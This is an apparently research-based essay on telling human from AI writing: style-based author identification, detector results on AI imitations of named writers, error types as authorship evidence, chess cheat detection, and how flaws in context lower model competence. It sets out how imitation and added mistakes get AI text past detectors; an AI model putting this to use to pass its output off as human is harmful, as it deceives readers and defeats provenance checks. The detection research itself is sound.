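An author's style includes subject matter as well as wording. Fable 5.2 attributed "Lost Child", a story in *The New Yorker* from September 2026, to Joyce Carol Oates with 93% confidence. It cited fragments without subjects, sentences beginning with "For" and menacing speech without quotation marks, but described the pairing of this syntax with the subject matter as decisive. For a review in *Nature Sustainability*, it combined the reviewer's mention of being a wellbeing researcher, a specialist reading of one economic paradox, British spelling and faintly non-native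 syntax. By its own account, the reading of the paradox left only a few specialists, and the spelling and syntax ruled out most of them.

Desai and colleagues tested how much topic alone contributes, using 34 recent papers on language processing. They gave Opus 5.5 five keywords about each paper and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem. It named an author of the paper in 12% of cases, and in 53% when given the title and abstract. When it instead read the full text and was asked who wrote it, it named an author of 76% of the papers. A paper's subject therefore reveals a good deal about who wrote it, but the text adds something, whether in style or in finer detail.

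Paraphrase separates the two more directly. Gemini 4 Argon rewrote texts twice each, with instructions to hide the author's style and keep the content, and the models then tried again to name the authors:

| Texts | Judging model | Named correctly before | Named correctly after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 41% | 15–16% |
| Published peer reviews | Opus 5.5 and Argon | 21–24% | 15% |
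| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Stories | Argon | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |

After the rewriting, Opus 5.5 correctly attributed nearly two thirds fewer private reviews, so wording must have mattered a great deal for them. The drop was much smaller for stories and papers. Of 34 stories by writers whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it correctly attributed 32 before the rewriting and between 27 and 28 on average afterwards.

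These results complicate the use of style as evidence of human authorship. The models could often name the person whose ideas a paraphrased text expressed, even though an AI system had written every sentence. A correct identification is therefore good evidence of whose ideas the text contains, but not that a person wrote it. For example, a judge who recognized Oates in a rewritten story and inferred that a person had chosen the words would be wrong.

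### Specific detail

Local detail often identifies an author more reliably than rhythm or punctuation. In the extreme case, a reviewer tells the authors to cite the reviewer's own papers. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer in 80% of the 106 published reviews that cited the reviewer's own work, compared with 17% of the other 1,453.

Ordinary detail can also point to a human author without identifying anyone. Frontier models treat precise factual and technical details as signs of human ideas, and earlier research on the detector IdeaLens suggests what makes a detail precise. Human ideas tended to contain details that depended on one another and tied a claim to one instance, while AI ideas tended to contain remedies that would still apply to a different problem. For example, "The authors should add more baselines" could appear in any review, but "The gain in the second experiment disappears if you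 drop the three longest documents, which all come from the same court" fits only one paper.

That substitution test is more demanding than counting names and numbers, which is closer to what older models seem to have done. GPT-3.5 took the records and statistics in a history of Brentford Football Club as evidence of a human author, and it happened to be right. The same reasoning leads to mistakes when an AI text is detailed, which may be why most of the fallible judges that Yuan and colleagues compared mentioned specifics more often when they mistook AI text for human writing.

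Specific details don't prove that a person wrote a text. A model can easily invent a street name, and a judge without web access can't always distinguish it from one a person remembered. A user can also give a model real notes, so the model's prose contains authentic details.

### Why a particular person is stronger evidence than a human manner

Many people write informally, impatiently or with contractions, but AI systems can too. Suppose 30% of human reviews and 10% of AI reviews sound impatient. An impatient tone would then favour a human author by 3 to 1.

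If a reviewer with a particular combination of habits wrote 5 of 15,000 human reviews, that combination appears in about 1 human review in 3,000. An AI system would produce it by accident much less often. If it did so in 1 review in 300,000, the combination would favour a human author by 100 to 1. The likelihood ratio is high because an AI system is so unlikely to match a whole set of habits by accident, even if no single habit is good evidence on its own.

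The argument assumes that an AI review would match this reviewer's style only by chance. If one AI review in 30,000 deliberately imitates this reviewer, perhaps because the reviewer pasted in old reviews and asked for a new one in the same style, the ratio falls from 100 to about 9. Imitation weakens a personal style as evidence much as it weakens typing errors, but the imitator has to choose the right person, and most people have few imitators.

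Published reviews give a rough idea of the real ratio. Desai and colleagues report that Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-generated, and that the models correctly named the reviewer for only 1–4% of these. Opus 5.5 did so for 28% of the rest, so a correct identification was at least seven times as common among the reviews not labelled AI-generated. However, someone judging an unsigned review can't know whether the identification is correct and has only the model's confidence to go on.

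The absence of a recognisable style is only weak evidence that a text was written by AI. Fable 5.2 failed to identify the author of 69% of the Reddit comments, and most people have published far less than an active Reddit user. Even if no AI comment led to a correct identification, a failure would lower the odds that the author is human by only about 30%.

These experiments also did not test whether recognising a particular author makes a model more confident that the text is human-written, which matters most for an authorship estimate. The prompt stated that the author was human, so the models only had to identify which person it was. For the reasons above, an ideal predictor should become more confident, but a model that has learned how often people ask for imitations might not.

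### How well AI copies a named writer

In July 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation, published a test of three commercial detectors on imitations of real authors. The test used 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists, all published before 2022. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each read five passages by an author and wrote a new one in the same style, on a subject the model chose. Each model then wrote about the same topic from a prompt of a few words, with no author to imitate, so that any difference in detection could not be due to the topic.

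| Text | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly called AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain AI passages missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Imitations missed, all genres | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| Imitations missed, fiction | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| Imitations missed, blogs | 4% | 6% | 19% |
| Imitations missed, scientific writing | 25% | 24% | 29% |

The detectors caught most of the imitations, but a clean result is much weaker evidence of human authorship if the text could be an imitation. Pangram passed all the human passages and a tenth of the imitations as human, so a clean result is about 10 times as likely for a human passage as for an imitation. In scientific writing, it is only 4 times as likely. The ratio is lower still for particular systems, since Pangram missed 16 of Gemini's 33 scientific imitations.

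Scientific prose was the easiest to fake, possibly because it leaves the least room for personal style. Its conventions already make human scientists sound alike, so an imitator has less to get right. A novelist's style also includes plot and structure, and AI stories are organised differently from human ones even after an editor has cleaned up the wording. Five 500-word excerpts contain little information about how an author builds a whole story.

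The test measured whether detectors noticed the imitations, not whether the passages resembled the authors' writing. An imitation could go undetected just because the examples moved the model away from its usual wording. The test used the detector versions available in June 2026, and Epoch AI did not ask frontier models to judge. Desai and colleagues' collection does include 297 AI texts from this dataset, but these make up less than 2% of its fully AI documents, so the high overall accuracy is almost no evidence of how detectable the imitations are.

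Epoch AI's results also bear on uneven polish, because Pangram can return a verdict of "mixed", meaning part human and part AI. The published figures imply that it did so for 12 of the 297 imitations, all of which were written by AI. It never returned that verdict for any of the 495 human passages, so ordinary variation in published human prose does not trigger it. However, those passages came from finished work by established writers, and a draft that trails off into notes might get a different result.

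A second test comes closer to measuring likeness. Desai and colleagues gave Opus 5.5 only the username and forum of each of 565 Reddit accounts and had it write two comments in each account's style. The same model then tried to name the account from these comments. It succeeded with at least one imitation for 74 of the 166 accounts (45%) that it had both rated as familiar and recognised from the person's real comments. It succeeded for 9 of the 219 that it had rated as familiar but not recognised, and for none of the 149 that it had neither rated as familiar nor recognised.

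Opus 5.5 was both the imitator and the judge, so it may have recognised its own caricature of a person, and people who know the account might not be fooled. The result still shows that a model can use what it knows about a writer both to recognise that writer and to write like them. A predictor needs the second ability to continue a text as a particular human.

A model also tends to be best at imitating the people whose style it recognises most easily. A style is therefore the best evidence of a human author when the model recognises it easily but few people have reason to imitate it. A prolific contributor to a programming forum fits this description better than Joyce Carol Oates does.

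## Mistakes in reasoning and fact

Someone can imitate a writer's style or add typing errors without changing what a text claims, but a mistake in reasoning or fact changes the claims themselves. Language models make these mistakes too, and for years readers often took a factual error as a sign of machine writing, even though such mistakes may seem the most human imperfection. Whether a mistake is evidence of a human or a machine author depends largely on what kind of mistake it is.

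### Five kinds of mistake

A calculation slip is a wrong result from a method the author knows. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24, reaches 340 + 68 and writes 308 has forgotten to carry a one. *Mathematical Computation and Reasoning Errors by Large Language Models* (2025) listed arithmetic slips and faulty simplifications among the models' persistent errors. But models that write long computer-checked proofs should rarely get such sums wrong, so an isolated slip in a short calculation is probably evidence of a human author.

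Missing steps are weaker evidence, because good mathematicians deliberately omit steps they expect readers to fill in. Judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a collection of proofs by models, had to fail any proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't obvious, and to assume that the model could not have derived it. The rule was reasonable, since the models had been told not to skip steps, but a reader would rarely assume the same of a professor. A judge can also see a gap where there is none. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29 errors in proofs by Claude Opus, and two experts rejected three of them. The judge had compared those proofs with a longer one that covered a case the statement did not require.

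A common fallacy is a mistake that many people make independently because the wrong answer is tempting. If a car covers 60 km at 30 km/h and returns at 60 km/h, many people will say that its average speed is 45 km/h. It is 40 km/h, because the 120 km take three hours. A model's training data contains both the wrong answer and many warnings against it, so the fallacy could come from a person or a model. Someone who commits a fallacy once will probably commit it again. By contrast, the 26 errors that the experts confirmed in Opus's proofs all disappeared when the model proved the same statements again, which suggests that they were closer to slips than to fixed misconceptions.

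Both people and models get facts wrong, for example by dating the first Moon landing to 1968. How famous the fact is may help tell them apart. A famous date appears thousands of times in a model's training data and an obscure one perhaps twice, while people sometimes forget even well-known dates. A wrong date for the Moon landing in an otherwise knowledgeable essay therefore suggests a human author, but a wrong date for a minor treaty is weak evidence either way.

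Invented sources are the best evidence of AI among the five. People garble references, giving the wrong year or swapping two authors, but few make up an entire article with a plausible title and page numbers. Desai and colleagues found that the judging models associated invented sources with Gemini's news articles, and their profiles suggest how to recognize such sources. Gemini tends to give invented people common default names, while the speakers in Claude's articles deliver polished, aphoristic lines and often have a role instead of a name. An invented source does not prove that AI wrote the prose, because a student may ask an assistant for references and paste them into a self-written essay.

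### Factual errors as a sign of AI text

In 2020 and 2021, when GPT-2 and GPT-3 were the models to detect, a contradiction was a sensible reason to suspect a machine. A GPT-2 story might have a character die in one paragraph and be alive in the next. Yuan and colleagues cite work from those years by Ippolito and colleagues and by Clark and colleagues for the idea that factual errors and contradictions can be signs of machine text.

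Yuan and colleagues also searched the models' explanations for mentions of factuality, but they do not report how often they found them. Search terms such as "wrong" would have matched praise for error-free texts as well as mentions of errors.

Language models have learned from years of articles about chatbots that make things up, so some may treat any false statement as evidence of AI. GPT-5.5 showed the opposite association when it gave the absence of mistakes as one reason for attributing a text to a machine. No experiment has yet measured which association is stronger in current models.

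A judge can only use a mistake as a cue if it detects the mistake. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) tested whether models could find the first wrong step in students' solutions to school problems, and they had trouble even when given a correct solution. Today's models are far better at mathematics, but a judge without web access still can't check whether an obscure quotation is real. An invented detail that the judge misses might even make a text seem more human, because frontier models treat precise factual detail as a sign of human ideas.

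### How student errors differ from AI errors

Models and students often choose the same wrong answers. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on 3,202 multiple-choice questions that students had already answered. When a model chose one of the three wrong options, it was the students' most common wrong answer 49–59% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. But students who err also choose that answer more than a third of the time. In an example the paper uses to explain its scoring, 30% of students pick one wrong option, 20% another and 15% the third, so 46% of the students who err pick the most common one. If models do so about half the time, a popular wrong answer is almost no evidence of whether a student or a model gave it.

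Longer answers contain more information. Keramati, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models*, asked five models to write the kind of faulty programs that beginners write. Each program had to run and contain exactly one logical error. Two annotators then classified 205 programs by students and 196 by Claude Sonnet 4 without knowing who had written which:

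| Main fault in the program | Students | Claude Sonnet 4 | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong condition in a decision or loop | 25% | 46% | 1.9 to 1 for AI |
| Off by one, or a missed edge case | 12% | 22% | 1.8 to 1 for AI |
| Misunderstood task or algorithm | 15% | 17% | 1.2 to 1 for AI |
| Misused built-in method | 9% | 6% | 1.7 to 1 for a human |
| Variable scope, data type or endless loop | 11% | 1% | about 10 to 1 for a human |
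| Anything else, including several faults at once | 28% | 7% | 4 to 1 for a human |

The ratio of 10 to 1 is rough because it rests on 22 programs by students and two by Claude. Some of the difference in the last row comes from the instructions, since students were free to make several mistakes at once and Claude was not. Even so, someone who knew only these percentages and the main fault in each program could have guessed the author correctly about two thirds of the time. Knowing only that a program was wrong would not have helped, because all of them were.

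The annotators took 84% of Claude's programs for students' work. Keramati and colleagues don't report how often the annotators recognised students' programs as human, so this figure alone doesn't show how well they could tell the two apart. If they also judged 84% of the students' programs to be human, they could not tell them apart at all. The annotators also rated Claude's errors as more authentic than the students' own, at 4.27 against 3.78 out of 5, apparently because a single textbook misconception looks more like a student's error than the muddled errors students actually make. Laubrock's small models similarly weighted the signs of AI writing backwards.

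Not every model imitated students this well. Faulty programs by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro needed an average of 57 to 101 structural edits to match the most similar student program, depending on the model and prompt. Claude Sonnet 4's lowest average was 16. These edits cover the whole program, so a high count may reflect an unusual way of writing code more than an unusual error.

Errors made spontaneously are more relevant to an ordinary text than errors made on request. Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 functions (short units of a program) written by people and had ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen write each one from its description. They then checked all the versions with programs that scan code for likely defects. The number of warnings was a poor guide to the author. In Python, the human code had 429,247 warnings, ChatGPT's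 had 185,110 and Qwen's had 574,916. In Java, Qwen's code had the fewest warnings, followed by ChatGPT's, the human code and DeepSeek's.

The types of warning were more informative. Unused function arguments made up 6% of the warnings about human Python code and 18–37% of those about the models' code, a ratio of between 3 and 6 in favour of AI authorship. Direct use of another component's internals made up 47% of the warnings about human code and 4% of those about ChatGPT's, but the models had less opportunity to do this because they saw only a description of the function, not the surrounding project. These warnings also concern risky habits more often than false results, and most of the models are old, so the ratios only roughly indicate what today's models would produce.

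Other research on code is just as mixed on how many bugs models produce compared with people and how closely those bugs resemble human ones. *Is LLM-Generated Code More Maintainable & Reliable than Human-Written Code?* (2025) found fewer bugs in the models' solutions than in human solutions. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study in which OpenAI's early Codex model shared common mistakes with people, and another that identified ten bug patterns unlike human ones. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025), 44% of the bugs that models produced in error-prone code were identical to bugs from the code's own history.

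The number of mistakes mainly reflects how able the author is, how hard the task is and how carefully someone checked the result. People and models overlap on all of these, so a text with three mistakes could come from a good student or a weak model. The kind of mistake also reflects how the author produced the text, and people and models overlap less in how they do that.

The text around a mistake also matters as evidence of authorship. In *Unreliable in Practice?*, Nogueira, Vieira and colleagues (2026) examined 86,726 faulty programs by seven models and found that even the largest models often made simple mistakes, and that the code often failed to check its input. In research-level mathematics, *IMProofBench* (2025) reports that most models had the background knowledge for the problems, but Claude Opus 4.6 made logical errors in 40% of its answers. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation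 of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), an automatic grader sometimes gave high marks to proofs that had all the expected sections and lemmas but a false central claim. A human author who gets the central claim wrong is more likely than a model to show signs of trouble elsewhere, though none of these studies compared the models' proofs with human ones.

It is not yet known whether a language model can tell human mistakes from AI ones. Keramati and colleagues used human judges, and *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) did not test whether people could identify the source of its artificial errors. It found that producing a specific kind of wrong answer is much harder for a model than producing any wrong answer. But imitation may get easier. In *Learning to Make MISTAKEs*, Ross and Andreas (2025) trained models to reproduce the answers that follow from particular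 student misconceptions, and the models became more accurate at it.

### Errors as evidence in chess

Chess officials face a simpler version of the same problem when they decide whether a player's moves came from a hidden computer. Chess engines play far better than any person and can score every legal move, so officials can use them to measure the size of each error. A small number of errors proves little by itself because strong players make few, so officials need to know how many to expect at the player's rating, which summarises past results.

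Regan and Haworth (2011) provided a way to calculate this in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*. Their model gives each possible move i the probability

pᵢ = p₀ raised to the power exp((δᵢ ÷ s)ᶜ)

where p₀ is the probability of the best move and δᵢ is how much worse move i is, according to the engine. The player's sensitivity to small differences is s, with lower values for stronger players, and c governs how quickly large errors become rare. Take a position with only two moves, and let c be 1. If the second move is worse by exactly s, the player finds the better one about two thirds of the time. A stronger player with half that s finds it about four fifths of the time.

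The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of times an honest player will choose the engine's top move. Suppose the expected number over 200 moves is 100. The standard deviation is then at most about 7, so a player who chooses the engine's top move 125 times is at least 3.5 standard deviations above expectation. An honest player would do this about once in 4,300 samples of 200 moves. Officials who screen 10,000 such samples from honest players should expect two or three to look this suspicious, so they need a stricter threshold or some other evidence.

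This test counts agreements, but chess also shows why the kind of error matters. An engine weakened to a beginner's level makes mistakes that don't resemble a beginner's. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020) trained a model called Maia to predict the moves people make instead of the best ones. They built nine versions, each from the games of players in a different rating band. Maia predicted about half of all human moves, more than weakened engines did, and each version was most accurate for players near its own level. An official could use such a model to check whether a player's errors are typical of their rating. But a cheat could also copy Maia's moves, and the errors would then look human, so only their number could reveal the cheating.

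Prose lacks most of what makes the chess test work. An engine can score every legal move in a chess position, usually a few dozen, but nobody can list every sentence that might come next in an essay, let alone rank them by correctness. The test also uses the player's rating from earlier games, and the author of an unsigned text has no such record. Each game provides dozens of comparable decisions that the player can't take back. A short essay may contain only a few claims that a reader can check, and its author may have corrected mistakes before anyone else read it.

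The closest equivalent is a large set of similar exercises, such as a term's homework from a student whose earlier marks the teacher knows. The teacher could estimate how many errors to expect and of what kind, and become suspicious if they suddenly disappeared, although the student may have improved by studying.

### How a model can lose the mistakes of the people it learned from

*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) explains how a model that predicts human authors may still write text with fewer mistakes than any of them would make. The effect depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most probable choices. At temperature τ, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At a temperature of 1, it samples from its predictions unchanged. Near 0, it almost always makes the most probable choice.

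Imagine a chess position in which 40% of players find the right move and the other 60% split evenly between six different mistakes. A model that has learned these shares will find the right move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. At lower temperatures the mistakes fade, because no single one of them is popular. If half of the players make the same mistake, lowering the temperature has the opposite effect:

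| Temperature | Right move, if people make six different mistakes | Right move, if half of them make the same mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 73% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 98% | 29% |
| Close to 0 | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

At low temperature, a model in effect takes a majority vote among the people it learned from. Zhang and colleagues trained chess models only on games by players rated up to a fixed limit. The models with limits of 1,000 and 1,300 reached ratings of about 1,500 at low temperature. The model with a limit of 1,500 did not surpass its players, which the researchers attribute to less variety in the data. They also proved that a model sampling at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of the experts it imitates, because its expected score is the average of theirs.

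The same mechanism should affect which mistakes appear in a text. Slips such as forgetting to carry a one vary from person to person, so a low temperature should remove them. Errors that many people share, such as taking the simple average of two speeds over equal distances, could survive or even become more frequent. A text that repeats common fallacies but has no individual slips might therefore be a better sign of a model than a text with no mistakes.

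The vote picks out correct answers less reliably in prose than in chess. A model chooses one token at a time, and the same correct idea can begin with many different words, so correct continuations may split the vote and lose to a stock phrase. A long argument can also go wrong even though each of its sentences is the most probable one. Zhang and colleagues showed the effect for chess moves, but how much of it carries over to essays or proofs has not yet been measured.

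This matters for the plan to keep a model predicting human authors, because an operator who lowers the temperature to get more reliable work may also remove evidence of a human author. The model reads its own output as it writes, and a long passage with no idiosyncratic mistakes is less typical of a human draft. Such a passage is typical of a human textbook that several editors have checked, though, so the effect on the model's estimate of who the author is should depend on the kind of document it is continuing.

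### Do correct texts need mistakes?

A correct result is poor evidence of an AI author if many people could have produced it, so a deliberate mistake may be unnecessary. If a share q of human authors would get the result right, a correct result can multiply the odds of AI authorship by at most 1/q, and only if the AI never errs. This limit is 2 if half of the human authors would get it right, and about 1.1 if nine in ten would.

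Suppose that 90% of human solutions and 99% of AI solutions to an exercise are correct, and that humans wrote half of all the solutions. A correct solution lowers the probability that the author is human from 50% to 48%. A mistake raises it to 91%, provided that nobody adds mistakes on purpose. A mistake could therefore make a solution look more human, even though a correct solution is only slight evidence of an AI author.

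How strongly correctness counts against human authorship depends on how many of the people who would write such a text, rather than people in general, would get it right. Most adults could not prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers, but nearly every textbook that includes a proof gets it right. Correctness is therefore weak evidence against human authorship, even for fairly difficult mathematics, in the kind of document where human authors check their work.

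The objection is less convincing when a text contains many results. If people get each of 50 exercises right 95% of the time, independently of one another, only 8% will get all 50 right. A flawless AI is then about 13 times as likely as a person to produce a perfect set, even though each exercise is within human reach. Independence is again too strong an assumption, because a good student may get everything right and a weak one may fail ten exercises for the same reason. The true ratio is probably lower, but a long run of correct answers is still stronger evidence of AI authorship than a single correct answer.

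At the edge of human ability, q is tiny, so a correct result can be very strong evidence of AI authorship. A deliberate mistake would not weaken that evidence much. If a proof settles a famous problem except for one wrong sign that a reader can easily correct, hardly any human could have written the rest of it. A mistake serious enough to bring the work within ordinary human ability would probably invalidate the result.

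## How flaws in a text affect the correctness of what a model writes next

A flaw that makes an author look human can also make the author look careless or unskilled. A base model continuing a proof full of typos predicts what the writer of that proof would put next, and such a writer may well get the next step wrong. The model's implicit guess at the author's skill, its competence estimate, therefore directly affects whether the rest of the text will be correct.

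An invented example shows how one cue can move both estimates. A model is continuing a set of worked solutions that contain three typing errors so far, and there are three kinds of author who might have written them:

| Possible author | Probability before the errors | How many leave such errors | Probability after the errors | Next step correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful person | 40% | 5% | 19% | 95% |
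| Careless person | 20% | 40% | 77% | 60% |
| AI system | 40% | 1% | 4% | 95% |

The errors raise the probability of a human author from 60% to 96%. If the model samples from its predictions unchanged, they also lower the chance of a correct next step from 88% to 68%. Most of this drop occurs because the errors make a careless person more probable than a careful one. If 10% of each group left such errors, the probability of a human author would still rise to 94%, but the chance of a correct step would fall only to 84%.

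A low temperature could hide the effect, because even the careless people in this example usually get the step right.

When a model's output is less correct after a flaw, the flaw may simply have made the text harder to read, so the drop doesn't prove that the model lowered its estimate of the author's competence. A misspelt word reaches the model as an unfamiliar sequence of tokens, a missing word can remove a condition that the answer depends on, and a wrong line in a half-finished program can make the program hard to complete correctly. A model would do worse in all three cases even if it ignored the author.

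An experiment that separates the two explanations needs a flaw that leaves the rest of the task clear and solvable. The flaw should also be in text by the author whose writing the model continues, because a misspelt question is weak evidence of the skill of whoever answers it. Some experiments on chess, code and arithmetic come close to this design, but the studies of typing errors and patient messages put the flaws in a user's question.

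### Player skill in chess models

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models on 16 million online chess games. The models learned to predict the next character in game transcripts, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", without being given the rules or the players' ratings. A probe on the larger model still distinguished players rated below 1,550 from players rated above 2,050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for the same kind of probe on an untrained network.

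Karvonen then changed the estimate directly. Subtracting the model's average internal state in 2,000 games by weak players from its average in 2,000 games by strong ones gave a skill vector. The larger model played 5,000 games under each condition against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, and won this share of them, counting draws as half:

| Start of the game | Model unchanged | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
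|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

A record that begins with 20 random moves is as readable as any other, but it looks like a game between beginners. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill, and the model played far worse from these positions than from a normal start. Adding the skill vector, which shifts the model's internal state towards "strong player", recovered half of the difference, so the model evidently had more ability than it was using.

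The other half of the loss may come from the strangeness of the positions, the chess equivalent of hard-to-read text. The 99.4% figure also needs some caution, because the probe had learned from ordinary games and could choose only between two labels. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that flaws in a text can lower a model's competence estimate, and that a lower estimate makes the continuation worse.

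From a normal start, the vector added less than three points. Karvonen suggests this is because the average player in the training games had a rating of 1,690, already above the model's own ability. A higher competence estimate may help a model much less when nothing has lowered the estimate first.

In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) examined what happens inside a chess model when it plays like a weak player. They used Maia-2, a successor to the Maia models that takes the player's rating as an input instead of inferring it from the moves. They took more than a million positions where Maia-2 blunders at low ratings but finds the best move at high ones, and tested whether its internal states still contained 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. Probes detected the concepts with about 96% accuracy at every rating, so the model still represented the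 threats it failed to deal with.

The researchers then retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal states into moves. In the lowest rating band, the model's share of best moves rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Part of that gain comes from new training, because the new layer was trained on the moves Maia-2 plays at its highest rating. But amplifying the model's existing features for the relevant concepts also raised the share, to 42.7%, while amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%. The model's weak play therefore comes mostly from not using information it already contains.

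Maia-2 is given the rating, so these results show the effect of a competence estimate, not how a model forms one. *Chessformer* (2026) has some evidence on how a model might form such an estimate. Its model predicted human moves better when it was also given earlier positions from the game, particularly for low-rated players, probably because those positions provide information about the player.

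### Bugs in code that comes before the task

In the classic experiment on language models and flawed text, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave Codex 158 short programming problems (*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). Before each problem, they placed three others with solutions that were either all correct or all subtly wrong. The bugs were common ones, such as a loop that stops one step early, and the buggy programs often ran without an error message.

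Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code even if the previous code contained bugs helped only a little. *Inverse Scaling* (2023) points out that larger models still wrote more correct code than smaller ones after buggy examples.

The bugs were in finished solutions to other problems, so they did not make the new problem harder. Chen and colleagues thought unfamiliar input was unlikely to be a large factor, because the training data contained plenty of poor code. The remaining explanation is imitation, which fits the fact that the gap widens with model size, since larger models are better at predicting what usually follows buggy code. But three wrong solutions could also serve as examples of the kind of answer wanted, so the experiment can't show whether Codex inferred that the programmer was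 unskilled or just continued a pattern.

Codex also wrote worse code with no examples than after correct ones, so the surrounding text could improve its code as well as make it worse.

A later experiment produced much larger losses but is harder to interpret. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, gave models the first part of a program and asked for the rest. In one version they reversed a single operator, for example by changing a plus to a minus. One model, CodeGen-2B, got 54.9% of the programs right when the first part was correct, 3.1% when it had the reversed operator, and 9.3% when the model had no first part to work from.

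In these tasks, the model has to finish a program that already contains a bug. One task is to report whether a bank balance ever falls below zero, but the altered code subtracts each deposit instead of adding it. A programmer who noticed could still finish the function correctly by checking whether the reversed balance rises above zero, though few would write it that way. The bugs reduced the success rate from 54.9% to 3.1%, and it rose to 24.9% when another model rewrote the suspicious line first. The drop shows that these models rarely worked around a bug, but gives little indication of the level of skill they attributed to the programmer.

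The effect of real bugs is also hard to isolate because programmers tend to make mistakes in code that is difficult anyway. In *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, the models received only the code before a line that had once contained a bug, so their input did not include that bug. GPT-4 still completed 12.27% of these lines correctly, compared with 29.85% of ordinary lines. Simply comparing buggy files with clean ones could therefore make this difference in difficulty look like an effect of the bugs.

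### Errors in a model's own earlier answers

Newer models' own mistakes can also lead them to make more. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which a chosen share of answers were wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

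The models' accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Neither length nor readability explains the trend, since the histories were equally long and a wrong total is as easy to read as a right one. The scoring checked only whether the model had updated the previous total correctly, so starting from a wrong number did not count against it. A model that ignored the history and worked out the true total would have been marked wrong, but this is unlikely to explain the drop. The models answered without intermediate steps, and even large ones could not reliably add more than about six numbers that way.

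Even models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, got worse as the errors in the history increased, though they were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. Sinha and colleagues compare this to a drift towards a personality that makes errors. As with Codex, the results also fit a simpler explanation, that the model continues a pattern of right and wrong answers without representing anyone's skill.

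Reasoning before answering solved the problem, at least in the Qwen3 family. With thinking switched on, these models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of entirely wrong answers as after a correct one. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning had rewarded the models for completing tasks correctly, which may have weakened their tendency to write the most likely continuation. The system also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models' reasoning started afresh each turn and did not refer back to earlier answers. For models that did not think first, removing the earlier history also helped, but telling them to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

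*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) still describes the effect of earlier flaws on later correctness as independent of model scale and absent in thinking mode. In its experiments, inserting text into the history disrupted a running count far more than it disrupted the processing of each item. The history therefore matters more when the next step relies on it more. Essays and proofs rely heavily on their earlier parts, so a thinking model's success at addition may not carry over to a long argument that builds on a faulty lemma.

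### Typing errors in a question

Typing errors can damage the input itself, and results from the MulTypo program suggest that this damage accounts for much of the loss of correctness they cause. Zhao and colleagues used the program to add 10, 40 or 70 typing errors per 100 words to test questions in 12 languages. They tested 18 Gemma, Qwen and OLMo models, half base and half post-trained.

Flaws lowered accuracy more on some tasks than on others. At the lowest rate of flaws, the Qwen models were almost as good as before at judging whether one sentence follows from another. On multiple-choice questions about a passage, their score fell from just over 50 to about 45. On school mathematics, it fell from around 40 with clean text to around 27 at the highest rate. Scores showed the same general decline on competition problems from 2025 and 2026, so the effect is not limited to easy questions.

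Errors usually lowered larger models' scores less. With 10 errors per 100 words, the smallest Gemma model lost 9.9% of its average score across tasks and the largest lost 3.7%. For OLMo, the losses were 9.5% and 4.3%. The Qwen models did not follow the trend. The smallest and largest both lost 5.7%, and the middle one lost 8.2%.

The most informative comparison is between kinds of error. These are the scores of the post-trained Gemma 3 4B on school mathematics in four languages:

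| Errors per 100 words | Random changes | Edits from Wikipedia | MulTypo's keyboard slips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.9 | 53.3 | 53.8 |
| 40 | 26.0 | 36.2 | 42.7 |
| 70 | 12.0 | 16.4 | 38.8 |

Realistic slips hurt much less than random ones, presumably because such slips appear in the models' training text and the models can recover the intended word. The Wikipedia edits fit this explanation too, because some of them replace a word with one that has a different meaning, which no reader can reliably undo. If the losses came mainly from the impression of a careless writer, realistic slips would hurt at least as much as random ones, because they are better evidence of a person typing badly.

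The differences between languages support the same conclusion. At 10 errors per 100 words, Qwen's average score fell by 17.5% in Bengali but by 5.6% in English, and Gemma's English score rose slightly. A typing error is as much a sign of carelessness in Bengali as in English, but a model with less Bengali in its training data will recognise the misspelled word less reliably.

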